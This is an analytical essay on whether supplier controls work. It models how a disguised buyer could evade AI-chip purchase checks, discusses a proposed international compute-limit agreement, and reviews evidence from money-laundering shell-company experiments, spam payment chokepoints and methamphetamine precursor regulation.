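| Chance of catching each purchase | 1 purchase succeeds | 10 in a row succeed | 50 in a row succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
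| 5% | 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 10% | 90% | 35% | 0.5% |

A check that catches only one disguised purchase in twenty is nearly worthless against a terrorist group that needs a single purchase, but a company that needs fifty has about an 8% chance of getting them all.

The calculation assumes that the checks are independent of each other, but real checks often aren't. Suppose that half of all front companies have such good paperwork that no seller ever catches them, and sellers catch the other half 10% of the time. The average chance of being caught is still 5% per purchase, but a front company picked at random now has about a 50% chance of completing fifty purchases. In the extreme case, where a company's forged papers fool either every seller or none, that chance is 95%.

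Dependence can also help the sellers, because if they share information, each purchase may make the next one look more suspicious. If the chance of detection stays at 5% per order, a buyer has a 60% chance of completing ten orders. If it starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point with each order, the buyer's chance falls to 37%. This is a good reason for gatekeepers to talk to one another, as Tuch suggests.

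The other assumption is that one detection ends the scheme. If a buyer who loses an order can set up another front company and carry on, fifty successful orders take about 53 attempts on average, so the control adds about 5% to the number of orders. This is Reuter and Kleiman's tax, and the formula is the same as for seized drugs. Doubling the detection rate from 5% to 10% would then add only about three attempts. If one detection does end the scheme, the same doubling cuts the chance of success from 8% to 0.5%. Tracing a caught order back to the people behind it may therefore be more useful than catching more orders.

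With a 5% detection rate per order, a buyer who stops at the first detection or after fifty orders receives between 17 and 18 of them on average. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the buyer can do with a third of the chips. The buyer can also avoid the risk that accumulates over many orders by placing one huge order, unless sellers check large orders much more carefully than small ones. For anyone who fears a single catastrophic project, the relevant figure is the chance that at least one buyer succeeds, which is about 80% if there are twenty independent buyers, each with an 8% chance.

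### An agreement among supplier states

The most ambitious proposal based on this argument is to put the whole chip supply under international control. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could cause human extinction, and they want to prevent anyone from building it until it is safe, potentially for decades.

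Under the proposed agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, in an AI training run. The agreement would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban is strict enough that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the limit.

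To enforce these limits, coalition members would find the chips that already exist, track new ones from the factory, and monitor what people do with them. No one could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so sixteen of them running at half speed would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and about four years to reach 10^24. Ten such groups working together could reach 10^24 in less than five months if the slow connections between them caused no delay, and better chips would shorten that time. Distributed training is therefore a problem for this agreement too, so the coalition would want to know where even small numbers of chips go.

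Some plans would track only new chips, on the theory that they will soon far outnumber the old ones. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on how many chips go unmonitored. If ten thousand are enough for a dangerous project, it doesn't help that they are a tiny share of the world's total.

States outside the agreement would face export controls on chips and the equipment for making them. If those failed, members could use sanctions and eventually other means to disrupt a project. An outsider that ignored every rule would still have to obtain thousands of chips from an industry the coalition was watching. Current American controls have to work against China, which has its own chipmaker, SMIC. Under this plan, China would be one of the participating suppliers, so a third country refused chips by the United States could not simply buy them from China.

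This is a strong answer to the futility claim for most of the world, but not for the two leading members, the United States and China, which would already have chips and factories. The draft relies on their consent and on inspections to restrain them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that detecting secret cheating doesn't prevent a country from breaking out openly. If the coalition dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, which leaves less time to respond to a breakout.

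They also say that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign a deal. They estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a deal between the two countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before somebody else caught up. If those estimates are right, controls on third countries don't matter much until the two countries agree.

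### Who controls the controllers?

Supplier controls affect far more people than the ones they are meant to stop, and they give great power to whoever runs them. The usual comparison with uranium understates the difficulty. Large quantities of uranium go mainly into reactors or bombs, and an inspector can guard a reactor without knowing what anyone does with the electricity. With AI chips, someone has to examine a lot of lawful activity to find the forbidden work, or the control has to treat all large users alike. A chip control that targets forbidden work more precisely therefore tends to be more intrusive.

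Gatekeepers raise a smaller version of the same problem. Kraakman considered the harm to innocent third parties, but Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, objects that theories like his focus on preventing misconduct and give little attention to the rights of the people seeking access. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, warns that badly designed rules could give private enforcers "an expansive area of unaccountable authority". If a cloud provider wrongly refuses a start-up, the start-up may never learn why or have a court to appeal to.

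In the Scher agreement, an Executive Council would hold the power, with the United States and China as its initial members. Scher and colleagues say the small membership would keep the agreement flexible, and they accept that governments could abuse its tracking of chips and researchers. But they argue that the current course is far more dangerous. If a private company builds a superintelligence that does what it is told, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world, with little to stop them from making their power permanent. They add that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict exports, and that shared control, narrow legal powers and transparency would limit abuse.

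The comparison is persuasive only to someone who already expects superintelligence fairly soon and expects it to obey its owners. A reader who doubts either point would have to accept a definite concentration of power to avoid a speculative one. The reply also offers little reassurance to someone who would live under the council for decades and has no vote in either country, or whose vote in one of them has no effect.

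The objection is much weaker against modest controls. Sastry and colleagues, who list concentration of power among the main risks, recommend leaving small-scale compute alone, protecting privacy, reviewing the controls periodically and reserving them for risks that justify acting in advance. A know-your-customer check on an order for ten thousand chips is compatible with these recommendations. A worldwide limit of 16 H100s is harder to reconcile with them, because a university department could exceed it. Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research into better algorithms, since otherwise the limit would have to keep falling until it reached ordinary consumer computers. Their agreement would then have to monitor researchers as well as chips, and supplier controls would not stop a researcher who ignores the rules from thinking of a better algorithm.

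## Money laundering controls: do suppliers catch disguised customers?

A supplier control works only if sellers notice when a customer is lying. Finance is a good place to test whether they do, because banks in most rich countries have had a legal duty to screen customers since the 1980s or 1990s. Researchers have tested both banks and the firms that sell ready-made companies by writing to them as customers.

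Criminals need banks because large amounts of cash are bulky, conspicuous and slow to move across borders. Money laundering means hiding where the money came from so that its owner can bank and spend it.

### How the controls work

The rules come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of powerful governments founded in 1989. It cannot pass laws, but nearly every country has written its standards into national law. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021), a paper prepared for a central bank conference, describes how the pressure to comply is passed down: the FATF can blacklist a country that doesn't enforce the standards, the country's regulators can fine a bank that ignores them, and the bank is supposed to question the customer or turn them away.

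Before a bank opens an account, it must identify the customer and check riskier customers more closely, which regulators call the risk-based approach. Once the account is open, the bank must report suspicious transactions to a government office called a financial intelligence unit, usually without telling the customer. So a bank is both a bouncer and a whistleblower in Kraakman's sense. Carrying a suitcase of cash is legal, but if someone brings one to a bank, the bank should ask for proof of identity and of where the money came from, and tell the authorities.

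Shell companies make both duties harder. A shell company has no real business, but it can own property and hold a bank account. Anyone can set one up online within days for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. Most are lawful, but Mexico's Sinaloa cartel used shell companies from New Zealand and elsewhere to launder tens of millions of dollars through Latvian banks, according to Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Global Shell Games*.

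International rules therefore require that the authorities be able to find a company's beneficial owner, the real person behind it. In practice this depends on the firms that form companies for clients. If such a firm never asks for a passport, the police cannot get a copy from it later. One firm told the researchers that "no information is taken, so none can be given".

### Twenty-one imaginary consultants

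For *Global Shell Games*, Findley and colleagues invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails in their names to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted to set up a company, gave ordinary reasons such as tax and liability, and stressed confidentiality. In most of the emails, the consultant asked what identity documents the firm would need.

The researchers randomly assigned different versions of the email. In the low-risk version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. In the corruption version, he came from a country such as Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea and worked in government procurement. In the terrorism version, he was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who lived in Saudi Arabia and worked for Muslim charities. FATF guidance treats such details as warning signs.

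Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none. The table covers the international sample, which included only a few American firms.

| Customer | No reply | Refused | Asked for certified ID | Asked for weaker ID | Asked for no ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 45% | 11% | 19% | 16% | 8.7% |
| Corruption risk | 54% | 8% | 15% | 14% | 8.9% |
| Terrorism risk | 58% | 10% | 15% | 11% | 5.4% |

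The apparently corrupt official was as likely as the Norwegian to be offered an untraceable company, and less likely to be asked for certified papers. Firms were warier of the apparent terrorist. His chance of such an offer was more than a third lower, mostly because fewer firms answered him.

Most of the firms that never replied had reasons unrelated to risk. When the researchers sent them a harmless question under a new name, about nine in ten ignored that too. Counting every unanswered email as a refusal would therefore make the controls look much better.

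Findley and colleagues convert these percentages into a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of firms a customer must approach before one offers a company without identification. The count was 11.5 for the low-risk customer and 18.5 for the apparent terrorist. Sending seven more emails takes very little effort. If a buyer picks firms at random and each has a probability *q* of making the offer, the chance of at least one offer from *n* firms is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. After 50 emails, that chance is 99% for the low-risk customer and 94% for the apparent terrorist.

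The shell company buyer needs only one seller to agree, and he loses only the effort of writing an email each time one refuses. The chip buyer faces much more risk because he needs fifty purchases in a row and loses everything if one seller catches him.

The experiment is a limited test of disguise because the risky customers announced their warning signs. A careful criminal would have sent the Norwegian's email or paid somebody with a clean passport to pose as the owner, so the real odds of catching a liar are probably lower than these figures suggest. However, the researchers collected offers without buying any companies, so some firms might have asked for documents later.

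### Tax havens did better than Delaware

Untraceable companies were hardest to get in tax havens, where a customer had to approach about 25 firms to get one, compared with 12 in developing countries and fewer than 8 in rich ones. Allred, Findley and colleagues also report in *Anonymous shell companies* that firms in rich countries complied less than firms in tax havens or developing countries. In the separate American sample, more than 40% of the firms that replied asked for no identification, and firms in Delaware, Nevada and Wyoming were among the worst.

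No firm in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas offered an untraceable company. So gatekeepers can check customers' identities, and doing so can't be very expensive, because firms in poor countries do it more often than firms in rich ones. Findley and colleagues credit licensing and audits. Firms in several countries that regulate them had near-perfect records, whereas the United States did not license such firms. But a customer refused in Jersey can try a firm in Delaware instead.

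The emails also tested what might make firms more or less careful. Mentioning possible penalties under FATF standards did not significantly change the share of firms that asked for no documents. In the American sample, mentioning the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the national tax authority, cut that share from 11.1% to 7.6%. American firms have presumably heard of the IRS but may doubt that the FATF could penalize them. Offering extra money for confidentiality reduced the share of firms that demanded certified identification from 19% to 14%.

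Governments tightened the rules over the following decade, and the researchers repeated the exercise in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) found that the share of emails that led to an offer without identification rose from 8.7% to 10%. The share answered with a request for certified papers fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, though outright refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. The two rounds used different lists of firms, so the small rise in offers may not reflect a real change, but the results show no clear improvement.

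Britain and the European Union championed public registers of beneficial owners, one of the main reforms of that decade. Owners did not have to prove what they wrote, and nobody checked it. The British register, for example, included a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". The reform may therefore have had little effect.

The same paper compares countries' laws in 2010 with their firms' behaviour. Firms tended to behave better in countries with stricter laws, but differences in the laws accounted for only about 17% of the variation in behaviour between countries. The United States was the worst large outlier: its rules were much better than its firms' practice.

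### Would a bank notice?

A launderer has limited use for an untraceable company until it has a bank account, and banks face far more supervision than the firms that sell companies. For their next study, the researchers legally formed real shell companies in places with very different reputations, then wrote to about 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries to ask for accounts. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) lists the locations, including Bangladesh, Papua New Guinea, Pakistan, the British Virgin Islands and, for comparison, Australia and New Zealand.

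Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, report that banks barely distinguished between high-risk and low-risk companies, if at all, in whether they replied, offered an account or properly identified the owner. In the 2021 version, Findley and colleagues report that they asked 116 scholars of international political economy to predict the outcome, and the scholars expected banks to be highly sensitive to risk.

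Findley and colleagues think that banks follow organisational scripts, meaning fixed routines for handling any new company. A routine is a reasonable way to run a large bank, but a clerk following one may treat Papua New Guinea and New Zealand alike. Greed explains the results poorly. The emails gave the company's recent business as more than $500,000, $3 million or $30 million, and the amount made no significant difference either. A bank knowingly taking risks for money should have been keener on the $30 million customer.

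Banks did refuse more often when the company came from Pakistan or when the email said that the owner insisted on secrecy. The risk-based approach calls for checking such customers more thoroughly before accepting them, but the banks did not do this.

Only 22.7% of the 15,563 emails to banks got a reply, so these findings describe the minority of banks that answer strangers by email. A launderer would presumably also use those banks, or get someone to introduce them to a bank.

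Even when banks and intermediaries asked for further documents, about a third of their replies did not specify that the documents had to identify the beneficial owner, according to ICIJ. An employee's genuine passport would have been enough. A front company ordering AI chips through a salaried manager could pass the same sort of check without forging anything.

Senior FATF officials have made similar criticisms. Findley and colleagues quote the FATF's president complaining in 2021 that most supervisors and compliance officers take a "tick-box approach". Its executive secretary had said in 2019 that the preventive measures expected of banks had a "100% failure rate". By then regulators had imposed multi-billion-dollar fines on some of the world's biggest banks. Fear of fines probably makes a bank careful only about what the regulator inspects, so a bank whose regulator inspects completed forms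 will produce completed forms.

### Recovered money is a poor measure of deterrence

Critics of the system usually point to how little criminal money governments recover. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that governments recover well under 1% of what criminals launder. O'Meara (2018) reported for Radio New Zealand that the researcher Ronald Pol put the share at 0.2% of about $2 trillion a year worldwide, and at about 1% in New Zealand. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, lowered his global estimate to about 0.1%. The Marginal Revolution blog post *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the amounts behind it: governments recover $3 billion out of $3 trillion, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance and pay another $8 billion in penalties.

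These numbers are rough, and Pol himself warns that the data are poorly validated. *Figuring Out Why Money Laundering Wins*, from ACAMS, an association of anti-laundering specialists, puts compliance spending at $200 billion a year. Even at that figure, businesses would be spending more than sixty times what governments recover.

The low recovery rate does show that losing the money is a negligible cost for criminals. By Reuter and Kleiman's reasoning about seized drugs, a launderer who loses 0.1% of the money has to put in about $1.001 for every dollar that comes out. If the rules have a serious effect, it must therefore come from fees to professional launderers, the risk of prison, evidence for the police, or crimes that people decide not to commit because they could never spend the proceeds.

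The recovery rate does not measure how much laundering the controls deter. Suppose that criminals would launder $100 billion in a country without controls, and that the police seize 0.1% of what is laundered. The police recover $100 million if the controls deter nobody, but only $50 million if the controls deter half of the laundering. The rate is the same in both cases, and the police recover less money when the controls work better. If the controls deterred all laundering, the police would recover nothing. Pol (2018), in *Uncomfortable truths?*, fairly describes the seizure rate as only an "interim proxy" for effectiveness.

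Estimates of the total have a similar weakness. In *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps*, El Khoury (2026), an International Monetary Fund lawyer, reviews Oliver Bullough's book *Everybody Loves Our Dollars*. By El Khoury's account, Bullough argues that decades of effort have not meaningfully curtailed laundering and that it remains at roughly 2% to 5% of world GDP. Laundering could have halved, from 5% to 2.5%, and still be within that range. Even if the share has not changed, we don't know what it would have been without controls.

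The shell company experiments are strong evidence that the checks are easy to pass, but they don't show how many would-be criminals the system deters. They randomised the customers' emails and measured whether firms obeyed the existing laws. They did not vary the laws or measure how much crime took place. A fall in crime after one country tightened its rules, compared with similar countries that did not, would be much better evidence of deterrence, as would a rise in the fees that launderers charge.

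According to ACAMS, Bullough blames governments for deputising private firms instead of paying for more police and courts. This criticism applies to gatekeepers in general, and the experiments give it some support. But police investigating a fraud may still want the records that a bank had to keep, so policing is not a complete substitute for gatekeeping.

### What screening costs honest customers

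Nearly all bank customers are honest, so even a good check will mostly flag honest people. In an invented example, a bank has a million business customers, including 1,000 launderers. Its check flags 80% of the launderers and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. That is 800 launderers and 49,950 honest businesses, so fewer than one in sixty flagged customers is a launderer.

The bank now has to investigate about 50,000 customers or drop them. A careful investigation may cost more than a small account earns in a year, so dropping the customer is often cheaper. Banks have closed the accounts of whole categories of customers this way, including money transfer firms and charities working in war zones, a practice regulators call de-risking. It protects the bank from a penalty, but lawful customers lose their accounts.

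The bank experiment shows the mechanism on a small scale. All the companies were lawful, and their owner was a university researcher with real consulting work. When banks turned away his Pakistani company more often than his Australian one, they were refusing an academic because of where he had registered a company, not stopping a terrorist.

Checks also drive away customers who could pass them. In early 2012, a group of illegal online pharmacies began asking new buyers for photo identification to keep out investigators. One salesperson complained that only about 10% of his orders were now going through. These buyers had an unusual reason to withhold identification, but a lawful seller that asked for a passport would also lose some sales, and would know that a less careful competitor might get them.

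### Cutting off spammers' banks

The same pharmacies were part of the most encouraging case in finance. Around 2010, spam emails advertised counterfeit software, fake watches and drugs such as Viagra. The senders mostly worked on commission for larger organisations, called affiliate programs, which ran the websites, shipped the goods and took the payments.

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues tried to find which of spammers' suppliers would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam, traced the computers and companies behind the sites, and then bought advertised products. Payment details for 76 purchases showed which banks had received the money.

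Spammers could buy most of what they needed cheaply and from many suppliers. A new domain name could cost less than a dollar, about 900 companies could register one, and thousands of hosting providers could put the site online. But three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. One of them, in Azerbaijan, handled more than 60%.

Banks are harder to replace because they are cautious about accepting risky sellers. When a customer pays by card online, the customer's bank sends the money through a card network such as Visa to the seller's bank, known as the acquiring bank. If the customer later disputes the charge and the seller has vanished, the acquiring bank has to pay, so it investigates risky sellers before accepting them and often holds back part of their revenue as security. Levchenko and colleagues could not find even a middleman who would provide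 an account in less than five days. They kept ordering for four months after the study, and only one new bank appeared.

There were thousands of other banks in the world, but ordinary caution kept most of them from taking this business. That left the spammers dependent on the few willing banks, which were easy to find. This chokepoint was unusual because it came from most banks' caution rather than a shortage of banks.

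Soon afterwards trademark owners began to put pressure on the acquiring banks. A company whose products were being counterfeited would buy from a suspect site, trace the seller's account and complain to the card network. The network could then fine the acquiring bank and eventually expel it. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 affiliate programs over two years through 429 successful purchases, and obtained records of about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the account named in a complaint disappeared within 30 days.

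The table shows what McCoy and colleagues found when they next tried to buy from a program after one of its accounts had gone out of use.

| Next purchase | Account closed without a complaint (185) | Account closed after a complaint (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through at the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through at a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

By these figures, complaints mostly made sellers change banks, since the share that stopped selling altogether was almost the same in both columns. The comparison is imperfect because some of the other accounts had probably closed under pressure too, for example when a bank became nervous. Changing banks could cost a program far more than the few tens of dollars the investigator spent on a purchase. The program could lose weeks of sales and the money its old bank was holding, which in many cases could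 exceed $1 million.

The effect was much larger for counterfeit software. After complaints, no further purchase succeeded for 6 of the 16 software accounts, compared with 8 of 44 without complaints. Those numbers are small, but messages on the sellers' private forums also suggest a large effect. "The sun is setting on the OEM era," wrote one participant, using the trade's name for counterfeit software, and a week later another message said that all the programs had closed.

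McCoy and colleagues attribute the success against software sellers to the persistence of one large manufacturer, which pursued every program selling its products and then each new account those programs opened. Even a bank that specialised in risky customers had no reason to accept a seller whose account was certain to bring a complaint. The campaign against the pharmacies was less thorough, and most of them survived.

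### How the sellers fought back

The surviving programs adapted quickly. In 2010 nearly 90% of the pharmacies' transactions carried the correct code for medicines. After Visa began scrutinizing those codes more closely, many sellers described themselves as grocers or cosmetics shops, and by the last two months of the study about 70% of transactions were miscoded. One software program ran its payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency.

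Two other programs that sold counterfeit software found a gap in the complaints process. Only a trademark's owner could complain about its misuse, so the programs stopped selling the complaining manufacturer's products, continued to sell counterfeits of other manufacturers' products, and kept their banks.

McCoy and colleagues describe professional launderers who could register a string of shell companies with banks and sell access to the accounts. A seller then doesn't need to know how to fool a bank, because the launderer does it once and spreads the cost over many clients. This weakens any control that relies on amateurs making mistakes, but catching one launderer can cut off many sellers.

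The remaining option was to stop using banks. Some software sellers tried Bitcoin, the first widely used cryptocurrency, without success. vDOS, a service that knocked websites offline for a fee, later lost access to PayPal. In *Undermining Cybercrime*, Pandey, Brunt and McCoy analysed its leaked records from 2014 to 2016 and found that customers who had used regulated payments were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin.

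These cases are weak evidence of how well cryptocurrency works for laundering, because the sellers' problem was getting customers to pay with it. Someone buying cheap Viagra may give up if asked to learn a new payment system, but a launderer moving millions has a strong reason to learn it and needs only one counterparty willing to exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. This is probably one reason El Khoury's review describes laundering as adapting faster than the systems meant to contain it.

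### Whether a refused customer can go next door

The spammers' banks and the firms selling shell companies were under different pressure. The banks were no more scrupulous, and some had knowingly specialised in doubtful customers, but Visa fined them over particular accounts that investigators had traced, and they could end the trouble by closing those accounts. A Nevada firm that sold a shell company without asking for a passport broke an international standard, but it had no licence that could be revoked.

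The number of willing suppliers also mattered. In the first shell company experiment, 616 emails each produced an offer with no identification required. The researchers wrote to each firm about twice, so at least 300 firms must have been willing. Closing 290 of them would still leave a buyer with at least ten. The spammers, by contrast, had three main banks, and all three needed the same card networks.

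Those networks extended the control beyond any one government's reach. Levchenko and colleagues pointed out that selling unlicensed copies of Western drugs may not have been illegal where some of the banks were. But a bank in Azerbaijan or Latvia could not reach Western shoppers without Visa or Mastercard. Discover's *How to Stop Spammers* describes the researchers' further idea that, if a bank would not cooperate, the networks could refuse to settle payments from American cards to known spammers' accounts.

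The spammers were also unusually easy to catch. They had to advertise to strangers, so an investigator could buy from them and see which bank took the money. They also needed the account to keep working through thousands of small sales. Launderers don't advertise, and someone who wants one untraceable company needs only one firm to agree to provide it. A buyer of AI chips is somewhere in between, because he can hide his name as a launderer does but has to keep buying if he wants to keep up with his rivals.

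## Drug precursor controls: do evaders switch to other inputs?

A drug maker who loses a chemical supplier has more options than a spammer who lost his bank and needed another one. He can find another supplier, start from a different chemical, or leave the business to someone in a country with looser rules. Governments have restricted drug ingredients since the late 1980s, so there is a long record, especially for methamphetamine, of how quickly drug makers find substitutes.

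### Lists, licences and cold medicine

A precursor is a chemical from which people make an illegal drug. Most precursors also have lawful uses, so governments usually try to screen buyers instead of banning the chemical. The 1988 UN convention on drug trafficking lists chemicals that its members must control, and officials call adding a chemical to the list "scheduling". Before a scheduled chemical leaves a country, the exporting government can notify the importing government, which can check that the buyer is a real business.

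National rules add duties for sellers. A 1989 US law made wholesalers record who bought listed chemicals and let the police examine those records. Other rules require a licence to make or distribute such chemicals. In shops, the main target has been pseudoephedrine, a decongestant in cold medicines that is also used to make methamphetamine. Since 2006, federal law has limited how much of it Americans can buy, set rules for how shops store it and required shops to record customers' details. Mississippi went further in 2010 and required a prescription.

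Chemical wholesalers and pharmacists are therefore gatekeepers, like banks. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) notice *Ephedrine and Pseudoephedrine Drug Products are used in Illicit Methamphetamine Manufacture* warns them that they need to know their customers. But while a bank must be suspicious of dirty money in any form, a chemical seller's special duties cover only listed chemicals, so a chemist making illegal drugs can look for an unlisted substitute.

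*Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025) describes "designer precursors", which producers create to get around the rules and which often have no lawful use. Producers can also make the controlled precursor themselves from an uncontrolled chemical.

### The 1995 closures

In April 1994 the DEA began to require records and reports for sales of tablets containing ephedrine, then a common starting point for methamphetamine. Shortly afterwards, according to DEA's *Combination Ephedrine and Pseudoephedrine Drug Products Are Being Seized*, illegal laboratories made a "dramatic change" in their precursors, switching to products the new rules did not cover.

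The DEA then targeted the sellers. The US Department of Justice reported that between May and December 1995 agents seized over 25 tonnes of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine from three "rogue" chemical companies supplying illegal laboratories. Officials also stopped 20 domestic shipments totalling almost 31 tonnes, and legitimate companies voluntarily held back another 15.5 tonnes.

Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, measured what happened after the suppliers closed. They took price and purity from the DEA's records of drugs it had bought or seized. To measure the effects on users, they used California data on hospital and treatment admissions, arrests, and drug tests of people under arrest. They looked for a sudden change in these series at the time of the closures, and checked whether the data for other drugs changed at the same time.

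The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions for amphetamines fell by 50% and treatment admissions by 35%, while methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55%. Hospital admissions for marijuana, heroin and cocaine did not change, so a general shift in drug use or hospital practice probably doesn't explain the drop in amphetamine admissions. There was no clear evidence of a substantial drop in property or violent crime.

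The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests had nearly recovered within eighteen. Dobkin and Nicosia argue that the shock was large because two suppliers had provided more than half of the precursors that American methamphetamine producers used. They attribute the recovery to producers finding other sources and other chemicals.

This is good evidence against the pure form of the futility claim. Nobody in the methamphetamine trade had become more law-abiding, yet for several months producers could not supply their customers as before. The episode also suggests that a chokepoint may not last. The two companies dominated the market because they were convenient, and other firms could sell the same chemicals once those companies were gone.

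### Small laboratories and large ones

Ten years later, American states tried to stop small producers from making methamphetamine in kitchens and sheds with pharmacy cold medicine. Between 2004 and 2006, many states required stores to keep medicine containing pseudoephedrine behind the counter and limited how much people could buy. A federal law did the same shortly afterward. Because the states acted at different times, researchers could compare those that already had a law with those that did not. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) estimated in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* that the laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories operating in a state by 36%.

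Giommoni and colleagues report that the same study found no change in methamphetamine's price, in arrests or in consumption. After Mississippi introduced its prescription rule, seizures of laboratories fell by between 50% and 77%, depending on the study, but the price did not change. Closing laboratories did not make the drug scarce, though it still has some value because laboratories catch fire and poison the people who live in them.

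Imports from Mexico replaced lost domestic production. In a 2023 study included in the review by Giommoni and colleagues, Freylejer and Orr estimated that the controls raised the cost of producing methamphetamine in the United States by 114% to 190%. Far from the Mexican border, the imported share of the drug rose from 40% to between 60% and 75%. The switch to imports offset 62% to 83% of the price rise that the controls would otherwise have caused.

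The review describes the remaining price rise as minimal, but its table puts it at 30% to 35% near the border and 40% to 55% far from it. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that prices did not change. Both studies found that imports weakened the laws' effect, but their findings differ on whether buyers paid more.

Some small producers also got around the limits without changing their chemistry. The Department of Justice describes individuals and criminal groups who bought the permitted amount, or slightly less, at one shop after another. A purchase limit works only if each shop can check what a buyer has already bought elsewhere. Queensland, Australia, tried to fix this by linking pharmacies' sales records electronically, but studies disagree about whether production fell, and imported methamphetamine was again available.

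Meanwhile, Mexico was tightening its own rules. It began restricting imports of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in 2005. In 2007 it announced that it would ban imports of both chemicals in 2008 and any use of them by 2009. Also in 2007, it closed a pharmaceutical company that had been diverting chemicals to drug producers.

The closure disrupted the market much more than the bans did. In the studies that Giommoni and colleagues collected, methamphetamine treatment admissions fell by 56% in Mexico and 48% in Texas after the company closed. The share of Americans who reported using the drug in the past month fell by 45% and had only partly recovered by 2013. The 2008 ban had no measurable effect in the United States. By then, large producers may already have lost their best source of pseudoephedrine and begun making the drug without it.

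For a while, the shortage moved production back to the United States. When Mexican output fell in 2007 and 2008, American users and dealers made more of their own, according to the Department of Justice. Mexican output recovered in 2009, but American output did not fall in response.

In the long run, the large producers got around the controls. UNODC's *Methamphetamine supply in North America*, part of the UN drug office's World Drug Report 2026, describes a shift in manufacture from the United States to Mexico over two decades. Most of the precursors that Mexican authorities now seize belong to a different chemical family from those in cold medicine. The replacement may have been inferior at first, since the more potent form of the drug became much rarer in American seizures after Mexico's 2005 restrictions. But between 2021 and 2024, purity in the United States was steady at about 95%,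 partly because Mexican laboratories had learned to recycle their waste.

Home methamphetamine producers who could no longer buy cold medicine usually had no other method, while large organisations could hire chemists, test a new process and spread the cost over tonnes of product. The controls therefore removed the weakest producers and left the market to those best able to evade the next control.

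### Switching back

Producers may also switch back to older ingredients. UNODC's *Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories*, from the same 2026 report, finds that they relied increasingly on the newer family of chemicals between 2014 and 2021. Some of those chemicals then came under international control. After 2022, producers in some countries seem to have gone back to ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which made up about two thirds of the methamphetamine precursors that authorities seized in 2024.

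Producers' choice of inputs also depends on what is available locally. The newer chemicals still dominate in Mexico and Europe, while producers in East and South-East Asia and Africa mostly use ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. In Afghanistan, producers long relied on ephedra, a plant that grows there, so controls on imported chemicals had little effect on them.

The UN figures also suggest that authorities are disrupting less methamphetamine production. From 2014 to 2024, worldwide seizures of methamphetamine tripled, while the reported quantity of intercepted precursors fell by 85% and the number of dismantled laboratories fell by 94%. UNODC attributes this to larger laboratories, moves to countries with weaker controls and a narrower definition of "laboratory" in official reports. Because the narrower definition changes only the count, the true decline in dismantled laboratories must be smaller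 than 94%.

### The Czech Republic

The European methamphetamine market provides a second natural experiment. The Czech Republic has had an established market since the 1970s, supplied mostly by small producers who made the drug from cold medicine. In 2009 its government began to restrict sales of medicines containing pseudoephedrine, but not all of its neighbours did the same.

Petruželka and Barták (2020), in *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, examined monthly arrests and hospital cases from 2004 to 2016. The rules arrived in stages, so the researchers had no single date to test. They instead searched each series for "structural breaks", the points at which its average level changes, without specifying dates in advance. They used heroin as a comparison.

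Methamphetamine arrests and poisonings did not drop in 2009 or soon after, as they should have if the restrictions had worked. Arrests rose in early 2013 from an average of 111.5 a month to 158.3, and non-fatal poisonings doubled later that year, from 2.2 to 4.4 a month. The police made drug markets a priority in 2013, which probably explains much of the rise in arrests.

The mix of people the police arrested had changed earlier. Arrests of foreigners for methamphetamine rose from 3.3 to 7.8 a month at a break in June 2009, and then to 14.9 in 2013. Producers had started to get the medicine they used from neighbouring countries, and industrial-scale laboratories appeared in a market that small ones had dominated. Petruželka and Barták conclude that the rules plausibly shifted supply towards organised and foreign groups without shrinking the market.

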